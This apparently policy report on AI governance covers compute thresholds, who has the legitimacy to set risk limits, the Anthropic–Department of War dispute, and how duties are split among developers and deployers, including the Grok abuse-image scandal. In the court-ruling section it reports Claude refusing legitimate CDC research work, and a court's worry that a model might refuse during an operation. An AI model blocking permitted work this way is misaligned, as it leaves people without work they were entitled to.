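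The weakness of these thresholds is that the relation between computation and skill keeps changing. In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo support thresholds but warn that better algorithms and techniques such as distillation can make a fixed number obsolete. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, so that the small model acquires some of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computation. The American laws count the computation a developer uses to train and then modify a model, but they don't mention the computation somebody else used to train the large model whose answers it learned from.

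Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of skill by two-thirds every year, and training a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today. Next year a developer could match that model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American threshold. After three years it would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold too. The laws would still apply to the newest and largest models, which may be the right ones to watch for new dangers, but no longer to companies that reproduce a known danger.

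A cost threshold becomes outdated in a different way. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million when legislators write the law and the price then halves, a developer can use almost 2 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching the threshold. SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds, so falling prices would have exempted increasingly capable models. SB 53 avoided this problem by leaving out the cost threshold.

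The revenue test protects small firms from paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could train the world's most powerful model and have to file only the shorter report with California. Because the test uses the previous calendar year, a company whose sales surge in January 2027 would not have the main duty until 2028. A threshold based on training spending or investment raised would identify well-resourced developers sooner, which matters for a law about catastrophe.

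Computation works best as a first filter. Legislators can use it to determine which models need testing, then base the strictness of the duties on the test results. The EU comes closer to this than the American states do, because the Commission can bring a small model under the rules if it turns out to be dangerous, and a developer can argue that a large one is harmless. However, developers below the threshold cannot be sure of staying outside the rules. A state that prefers a fixed threshold could still add one sentence extending the main duties to any developer whose own tests show that a model gives expert-level help with a weapon. This would give small companies a reason not to test, so the law would also need to require some basic tests.

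Somebody will have to update whatever threshold a drafter picks. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have reset the computation threshold every year by regulation, with the approval of a new board. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of Parliament. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but under the final version the Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the legislature. That makes SB 53 the slowest of the three to update, although Newsom, who signed it, had insisted that any framework keep pace with the technology.

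## Deciding who sets the priorities

California's legislators defined a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties and left each developer to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before taking action. Both the legislators and the developers had the power to make those decisions. *Legitimacy* is the right to decide for others, as opposed to the power to do so. A company can have complete control over a model and still have a weak claim to decide what risks strangers should bear because of it.

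### Tests of legitimacy

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* comes from consent and representation. For example, people may accept a law because legislators they elected voted for it. *Output legitimacy* comes from good results. Few voters could name the members of their central bank's interest-rate committee, but most tolerate its decisions as long as prices stay fairly stable.

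Vivien Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy* in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It depends on what happens between the vote and the result, including whether officials work in the open, follow their own rules, listen to people and answer for mistakes. She argued that good results and wide participation can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Fair procedure can't make up for a bad policy, but a corrupt or secretive procedure can discredit a good one.

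According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody knows who is affected until the decision has been made. If a state refuses to allow a model that could help design pathogens, the refusal mainly affects the developer and its customers, but if it allows the model and something goes wrong, the victims could live anywhere. Goodin concluded that a strict version of the principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Nobody will organise votes on that scale, but a drafter can still ask any decision-maker which affected people have no way to make their views heard, and what it did to find out what they think.

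### Companies

A developer decides alone, in its safety framework, which dangers matter and what evidence would show that a model has reached a dangerous level. It can also rewrite the framework. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but doesn't require anyone else to agree to the change.

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

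The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may not make anyone safer. Its rivals would release similar models anyway, and it would lose money and influence it could have used to improve the industry's habits. The argument against is that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back, and a competitor will nearly always be close behind. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The people who would bear the risk had no say in making the promise or withdrawing it, though Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone achieves little.

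The general case for letting companies decide is that the engineers who trained a model know many of its weaknesses before anyone outside has used it, and they can change a filter in an afternoon. The case against is that companies have a conflict of interest. They earn nothing from a model until they release it, so their staff may, in good faith, read borderline evidence as reassuring.

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how companies present this arrangement to the public. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots were popular, then searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability". By July 2025 they had collected 75 documents: 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research pages. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how the wording of a text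 gives some people authority and what it leaves out. Two of the researchers developed a set of codes using samples of the documents, and one then applied them to all 75.

They found that the companies spread responsibility for preventing harm across themselves, their users, governments and civil society. The companies wrote much less clearly about accountability, meaning who has to explain a harm and face the consequences afterwards. The companies also emphasised their own committees. The first leaders of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, included Sam Altman, the chief executive of the company it was advising.

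The companies welcomed regulation, within limits. Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments not to change liability law until thorough research had shown that existing law had failed. Anthropic also compared testing AI models to monitoring radiation at nuclear plants and test-flying new aircraft. That comparison supports outside control more than self-regulation, because a manufacturer can't decide on its own that a new aircraft may carry passengers.

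Two of the companies have conceded part of the case against them. Google wrote that some uses of AI could transform society so much that leaving the standards to companies "would be undemocratic". But it also called self-regulation and co-regulation the most effective approach in the "vast majority of instances", so De and colleagues read the concession as a way for Google to keep its authority over everything else. OpenAI wrote that everyone affected "should have a significant say in how AI develops further", which is nearly the all-affected principle. It presented gradual release as a way to involve people, because they could try the tools themselves. But although ChatGPT users can complain or stop using it, a welfare claimant can't stop an official from running their case through a model.

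The study examines only what the companies say, so it can't show whether they behave well. It also has no comparison group. A car maker's website might be just as vague about who pays after a crash, since few lawyers would advise any company to accept liability voluntarily. The study's data also predate the passage of California's SB 53, which made some of these voluntary practices legal duties.

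### Presidents and ministers

An elected president can claim voters' consent, which a company lacks. Executive branches can also change priorities quickly, as the British and American governments did when they renamed their AI safety institutes, and they can negotiate with companies directly.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, counts it among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the administration has largely favoured. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before release,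 but none has become law.

The main advantage of an accord is speed, because it needs no vote in Congress. For the same reason, it has less legitimacy than a statute. The companies that agreed to its terms are the ones it is supposed to restrain, people harmed by AI had no vote on it, and no court can enforce it if a signatory stops complying. Electing the president doesn't mean voters agreed to let the industry police itself.

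### Anthropic and the Department of War

Before signing the Accord, Trump and Anthropic had spent most of the year disputing who may limit the military's use of AI. The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used a version of Claude made for national security since March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed history of the conflict. The terms of use allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

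In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, which lets the government keep a company's products out of defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

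Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose its own contractors, but argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He also argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

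These two arguments need different kinds of authority. Claude's maker knows more than most people about whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, because that is a question about its product. How closely a government may watch its own citizens is mainly a political question, which an AI company has no special knowledge or mandate to answer. Amodei did make one technical point about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A supplier can also ordinarily turn down a job without claiming to govern anyone.

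Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. If every supplier set its own conditions, the limits on military action would depend on whose software the department used. Another company could impose limits that people who like Anthropic's two limits would dislike.

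"Veto" exaggerates the company's power, however. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the department used the model. The phrase "all lawful uses" also leaves the department to judge what is lawful, often in secret, until a court or Congress intervenes.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both, in different courts.

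The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, which left a lack of trust as the only reason specific to Anthropic. The court accepted that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked, but ruled that it could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for its opinions.

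On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. A model that refused to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths. The California court had described what appears to be the same refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

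The rulings differ partly because they apply different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

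The courts also disagreed about motive. The California judge concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the Washington majority held that the designation followed from the company's refusal of a contract term and was unrelated to its advocacy. Both courts found that the department had skipped steps it owed the company before acting, but the Washington majority considered the error harmless.

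Seventeen former national security officials disagreed with that majority. In their filing of 20 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they called "conclusion first and justification later" the mark of a pretext. They also warned that developers could not keep promises about safety if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

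On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government opposed this, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under one statute, while the California court's injunction blocks the wider designation under the other.

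The two courts decided how severely the government may treat a company that insists on its own limits, but not who ought to set limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. The president had the stronger claim to consent but followed the weaker procedure. Both sides said they were acting for the public, but the Americans whom the department might watch had no representative in the negotiations.

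### Experts

Governments often turn to scientists when they don't trust a company's account of its own product. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is the most prominent attempt to do this for AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. About 30 countries, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, could nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the text.

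The International AI Safety Report describes risks and ways of managing them but does not recommend policies. This is partly practical, since governments that disagree about regulation can still sponsor a shared account of the evidence. It also reflects the limits of expertise. A virologist may be able to estimate how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but her expertise doesn't extend to how much extra danger people should accept in return for faster vaccine research. The UN's climate panel similarly aims to inform policy without prescribing it.

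The report reflects priorities even though it makes no recommendations. Its second edition left out bias, so a minister who reads it learns more about biological weapons than about biased decisions on benefits. Priorities also depend on which experts are chosen, and the MIT panel that ranked AI risks had very few members in Latin America or Africa. There is good reason to trust experts on facts, especially if they publish their disagreements, but nobody has agreed to let them choose which facts governments should care about.

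### Legislatures

Legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they are elected to make general rules, include the government's opponents, and have to vote in public. A president has only some of these advantages, and a company has none.

Legislators depend heavily on the industry for information and sometimes for wording. Time magazine reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that OpenAI had proposed changes to the EU AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation, and that some of those changes appeared in the final text. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill.

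It is proper for a company to send a legislator a draft. Somebody has to explain what 10²⁶ operations means, and the people who train models can do it. But legislators may adopt the company's view of the problem along with its wording. If a draft deals only with catastrophes, for instance, the committee might not think to ask about benefit decisions. Legislators could publish every outside draft they receive, with the sender's name, and pay for a competing draft from a group that represents people harmed by AI. They could also check what a company's draft omits, since omissions are easy to miss. The final text of SB 53, for example, doesn't show that the bill once required audits.

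A bigger difficulty is that a legislature's laws affect people who cannot vote for it. Californians elect the legislators who set rules for models that people use all over the world. The Netherlands had free elections throughout the childcare benefits scandal, but the foreign residents whom the algorithm treated as riskier could not vote in national ones. An elected body can therefore pass the test of consent while ignoring the people with the most to lose.

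### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. They chose participants to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2023).

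The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

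The exercise had one small, traceable effect on a product: Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But Anthropic had decided whom to invite, how to combine the statements and whether to use the result. Participants had a say in how a chatbot should talk to people but not in when the company should stop training a more powerful one.

*Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise by OpenAI. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI made some changes and decided against others. Participants influenced the rules, but the company chose the questions and made the final decisions.

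A *citizens' assembly* gives people more time and a better chance of changing something. Organisers choose residents by lottery, and the residents question witnesses and discuss the subject over several weekends before making recommendations. The usual model is Ireland's assembly on abortion, which had 99 citizens. In 2017 it recommended changing the constitution, and the following year voters approved a change in a referendum. The assembly mattered because parliament had agreed beforehand to consider its recommendations. Without a similar promise from somebody in power, an assembly on AI could easily produce a report that nobody has to answer.

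Surveys are cheaper but shallower, since respondents don't hear any evidence or face the consequences of their answers. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. A Gallup survey, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, and 72 per cent wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests. Both surveys predate the dispute over Claude, so opinions may have changed since. The figures suggest that many Americans wanted the government to regulate AI even though they doubted it would do so effectively, and also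 wanted independent testing. These views are compatible, because someone who doubts every institution has good reason to divide the work among several.

### Dividing up one decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that gives some help with making pathogens. All the numbers here are invented. Independent experts estimate that the release would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 20,000 people by between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Multiplying that increase by the deaths gives 2 to 20 extra expected deaths a year.

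| Question | Who settles it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the model add to the risk? | Independent experts, who publish their range and their disagreements | Between 2 and 20 expected deaths a year |
| How much added risk is acceptable? | The legislature, with advice from a citizens' assembly | No more than 10, using the upper estimate |
| How should the developer get below the limit? | The developer, with outside evaluators checking the result | Restrict the relevant functions to verified laboratories |

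The upper estimate of 20 is above the limit, so the developer can't release the model as it is. A filter that halves the risk would lower the upper estimate to 10, just within the limit. Restricting access to verified laboratories might cut the risk by four-fifths, which would lower the upper estimate to 4. The developer knows which measure will work best on its own model, so it can choose, as long as someone independent confirms the reduction.

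Philosophers of science have long objected to this kind of division. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't decide whether the evidence for a claim is strong enough without considering how bad it would be to be wrong. In the example, the model passes without any safeguards if the experts report only their lower estimate, and fails if they report only the upper one. An expert who picks a single "best" number has therefore partly decided what risk is acceptable. For this reason, the table requires the experts to publish the whole range and the legislature to decide which end counts. Experts still make some judgements of this kind, such as which studies to trust, but the legislature can make the one that matters most here.

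Technical methods can also favor some users over others. The CDC's researchers found that a safeguard in the commercial version of Claude hindered legitimate work. A rule that admits only verified laboratories may suit a large American university but exclude a small public health team in Malawi that can't produce the required paperwork. The developer should therefore have to hear appeals from people its safeguard shuts out, and report how many appeals it rejects.

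Legislators are also too slow to vote on every model. Under this division, they would set the limit once and review it every year or two, while a regulator applied it to each release. The executive could have an emergency power to halt a release for, say, 60 days, and only the legislature could extend the halt. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault should still act within hours, without waiting for permission.

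The hardest objection to answer is that the legislature may not act at all, which leaves the developer to choose a limit. The developer could at least publish the limit and the reasons for it, invite criticism before adopting it, and follow the same procedure for any later change. This would make the choice easier to challenge and give legislators a specific figure to replace, though the developer would still lack the public's consent.

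The same division would have helped in the dispute over Claude. Independent testers could have measured how often the model misidentifies targets. Congress could have decided whether the government may use AI to combine the records it buys about Americans. Anthropic could still have declined the contract, and the department could have bought another company's model, but neither would have set the limits on surveillance through a software licence.

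## Dividing duties between developers, deployers and others

A legal limit on a risk achieves little until someone specific is responsible for meeting it. Legislators usually assign that responsibility to those who can prevent the harm, those who contributed to it, or those whose role obliges them to act. Suppose a school gives its pupils a companion chatbot, and it encourages a depressed pupil to stop eating. The developer that trained the model could most easily change how it behaves. The firm that tuned it to keep children talking contributed to the harm. The school has a duty to look after its pupils, even if it did nothing wrong and cannot alter the software.

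### Whom the experts held responsible

The panel that ranked AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for each risk. The researchers defined responsibility on three grounds: *capability* (having the skills and resources to address the risk), *causal influence* (causing or contributing to the harm) and *obligation* (how far an actor should lead the effort). Panellists combined these into one rating, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They also rated each actor's vulnerability, meaning how exposed it is to the risk and how badly the harm would affect it.

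Developers of general-purpose models had a median responsibility of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 or 5 for most of them. People affected by AI systems without using them mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability, as did users. Infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, scored low on both, with a median vulnerability of 2 for most risks.

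The researchers point out that the public is also the most exposed to plane crashes and the side effects of medicines, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. In those industries, compulsory standards and liability give manufacturers a reason to protect other people. AI developers have less reason, because a developer that slows down to make a model safer bears the whole loss, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

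A legislator can fairly use these ratings as a starting presumption. They make it hard to claim that specialists expect users to protect themselves. But they can't justify a particular duty, since the panel did not compare measures or costs. A single rating also doesn't show the reasons behind it. A cloud company might score low because it contributes little to the harm, even though it could prevent a good deal of that harm by refusing a customer.

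Citing a high rating for developers as proof that they should act can also be circular. The definition of responsibility included obligation, so the rating partly reflects the panel's opinion that developers should act. The panel also agreed most about actors it rated very high or very low, and least about those it considered moderately responsible, where drafters most need help.

### The cheapest preventer

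The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the first ground more exact in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should put the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid accidents at the lowest cost. Legislators can use the same test to assign duties.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 pharmacies use the same language model to answer customers' questions, and it sometimes gets the side effects of medicines wrong. The developer can remove 60 per cent of the resulting harm by retraining the model for $2 million. The pharmacies could achieve the same reduction by each spending $10,000 on a program that checks the answers, for a total of $10 million. Giving the duty to the developer therefore saves $8 million. The developer can recover its costs by charging each pharmacy an extra $2,000, a fifth of what the pharmacy would have spent on its own program.

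This result depends on the number of deployers. If only 50 pharmacies used the model, they could do the job for $500,000 in total, a quarter of the developer's cost. The two costs are equal at 200 pharmacies. A popular general-purpose model has many thousands of deployers, which is probably the best economic reason for the panel's emphasis on developers.

Requiring everybody to act can be wasteful. Suppose the wrong answers do $5 million of harm, and retraining prevents $3 million of it at a cost of $2 million. Retraining is then justified. If the pharmacies' programs would catch 60 per cent of the remaining errors, they would prevent another $1.2 million of harm but cost $10 million. If the harm were instead $100 million and retraining prevented the same share, the programs would prevent $24 million and be well worth buying. A drafter should therefore require several layers of protection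 only for severe harms.

The answer is different if only the deployer can see the problem. Suppose a firm sells a score that predicts how much training a new recruit will need, and tells customers to use it only after hiring someone. Some employers use it to reject applicants, which shuts out people returning to work after a long illness. The score is accurate, and the developer never sees who was rejected. To find the misuse, the developer would have to inspect 1,000 employers at perhaps $15,000 each, or $15 million in total, and many would refuse. The employers could review their own hiring for $1,000 each, or $1 million in total.

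*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this split in knowledge across the whole supply chain. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how people will use them. Deployers adapt a model to the setting where the harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know best what they want from the system but may not know how it fails. So even when the deployer has the main duty, the developer needs a duty to pass on what it knows. In the hiring example, only the developer can warn employers that the score does not predict how well someone will do the job, and the warning takes little effort to write.

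The cheapest-preventer test is hard to apply because legislators rarely know the costs, and companies have a reason to exaggerate their own. A powerful supplier may also use its contracts to pass the work to customers who can't do it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users who lacked practical control. Some duties belong to a particular role regardless of cost. A welfare office that stops someone's benefit owes that person an explanation, even if the software supplier's call centre could provide one more cheaply.

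### The European division

The EU AI Act mostly uses *provider* where this report uses "developer". A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, or into service, under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in listed fields such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts.

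| Role | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; inform companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of the above; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | August 2025 |
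| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks throughout the system's life; check the training data for bias; design the system so that people can oversee it; show that it meets the rules before selling it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions; appoint competent people to oversee the system; monitor it and report problems; keep its logs for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |

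This division fits the pharmacy and hiring examples fairly well. Providers have the duties they can carry out once for all customers, and deployers have those that depend on local knowledge.

Some deployers must also complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it will affect and how it might harm those groups. They must also say who will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a regulator.

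This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer, which would have to follow the instructions for the training score but would not have to consider beforehand which applicants the score might harm. Since the employer is the only one who can easily see that misuse, the legislators arguably left out one of the deployers for whom an assessment would be most useful.

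The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

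### When a modifier becomes the provider

In the earlier example, a software firm trained a general-purpose model further on old benefit claims and sold the result to a city's welfare office. Under Article 25 of the act, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it gave the model a high-risk purpose. As *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises the article, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or makes a "substantial modification" to one. The previous provider is then no longer the provider of the modified system, but it must cooperate with the new one and give it the necessary information and technical assistance.

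Information is supposed to pass from the developer all the way to the claimants. The developer tells the software firm what the model can and can't do. The firm gives the welfare office instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how staff should oversee it. The office tells claimants that it uses the system and, if asked, must explain decisions to the people they seriously affect. The office also reports problems to the firm. Firms that supply components for a high-risk system need a written agreement with its provider on what information and help they will give.

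If one company in the supply chain doesn't pass on information, everyone after it can be left uninformed. The 2024 text of the act excused the earlier provider from handing over documents if it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Drafters elsewhere should be wary of copying that clause, because a company could escape the duty with one sentence in its terms of use, even if its customers kept turning the system into a high-risk one.

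Deployers could also exploit the phrase "substantial modification". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer could steer a model with carefully written text prompts instead of *fine-tuning* it (changing its internal numbers). The effect might be the same, but the deployer could argue that it had not modified the system enough to become a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds similar uncertainty about who counts as the provider of a modified general-purpose model, partly because the act never clearly defines an AI model.

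A test based on the system's new behaviour would be harder to avoid. If a bank changes a credit system so that it rejects a third more applicants, for example, the effect on applicants is the same whether the bank used training or prompts. But businesses would have to measure the system's behaviour before and after every change, and small ones might need help to do that.

### Colorado's lighter version

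Colorado's 2024 law resembled the European one. Besides the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, it required a risk management programme and yearly impact assessments for "high-risk" systems. In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block enforcement, and the federal government asked to join the case (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). In May, before the law had taken effect, legislators replaced it with one that doesn't use the term "high-risk".

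The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell deployers what a system is for, which uses are known to be harmful, what its limitations are and how a person should review its output. Deployers must tell people that they use the system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must look at the original evidence and must not simply default to the system's answer. However, deployers owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

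Colorado divides duties according to what each party knows, much as the European law does. The biggest difference is that Colorado doesn't require anyone to look for harm beforehand. An employer whose software rejects most applicants over 50 must explain each rejection to the applicant, but it doesn't have to check the rejections for a pattern. Each applicant sees only one decision, so applicants can't easily find the bias themselves.

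Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that companies may carry out assessments anyway, to protect themselves from discrimination claims under older laws. The new act divides fault in those cases between developer and deployer, and voids contracts in which one agrees to cover liability for the other's discrimination. Goodwin may be right about large companies with careful lawyers, but a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for, so it also has a reason to describe those uses as narrowly as possible. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, and legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra post.

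Colorado has a neater rule than the EU for people who modify AI systems. Someone who deliberately changes a system's purpose so that it influences decisions about jobs, loans or other covered matters becomes its developer, whether they used fine-tuning or prompts. But a bank could retrain a lending system on biased records for its own use and remain only a deployer, because the system's purpose would not have changed.

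### Grok, where one group had every role

These laws divide duties as if the developer and deployer were usually different companies. In early 2026, a single corporate group was the developer, deployer and platform in one of the most widely reported AI scandals. xAI developed Grok, a chatbot that can also generate and edit pictures. The social network X, which Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) described as a subsidiary of xAI, built Grok into its service and displayed its output. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats a platform as the deployer if the platform's own AI answers people in public.

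Users gave Grok photographs of real people, including children, and told it to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. She also cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

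X first emphasised users' responsibility. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Those users deserved blame, but xAI was much better placed to prevent the harm because it could block such requests for everyone at once. Police would have had to identify offenders one at a time across many countries, after the pictures had spread.

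The company then restricted the image tool to paying subscribers. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called this "not a solution", according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. By mid-January, X said it had stopped users from editing pictures to make them explicit. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) notes that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people, even when users said the people had not consented.

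Governments responded at very different speeds. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. The Express Tribune (2026) lists the Philippines as a third country with a temporary ban. A ban works at once, but it also cuts off all lawful users.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain itself, and on 12 January opened an investigation into whether X had protected people from illegal content. In February, the country's data protection regulator began investigating whether anyone had misused personal data to make the images (Bloomberg, *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images*, 2026). By mid-October, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law.

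Ofcom also said it could not investigate images created in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. A user could ask the same company's AI for the same picture on X or in the app, but only X had a legal duty that Ofcom could enforce. Ofcom had to rely on persuasion for the app, and the company added restrictions.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X had in effect chosen which parts of its service to examine. A drafter can prevent this by requiring platforms to assess every AI system they build into their service, whichever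 company in the group owns it.

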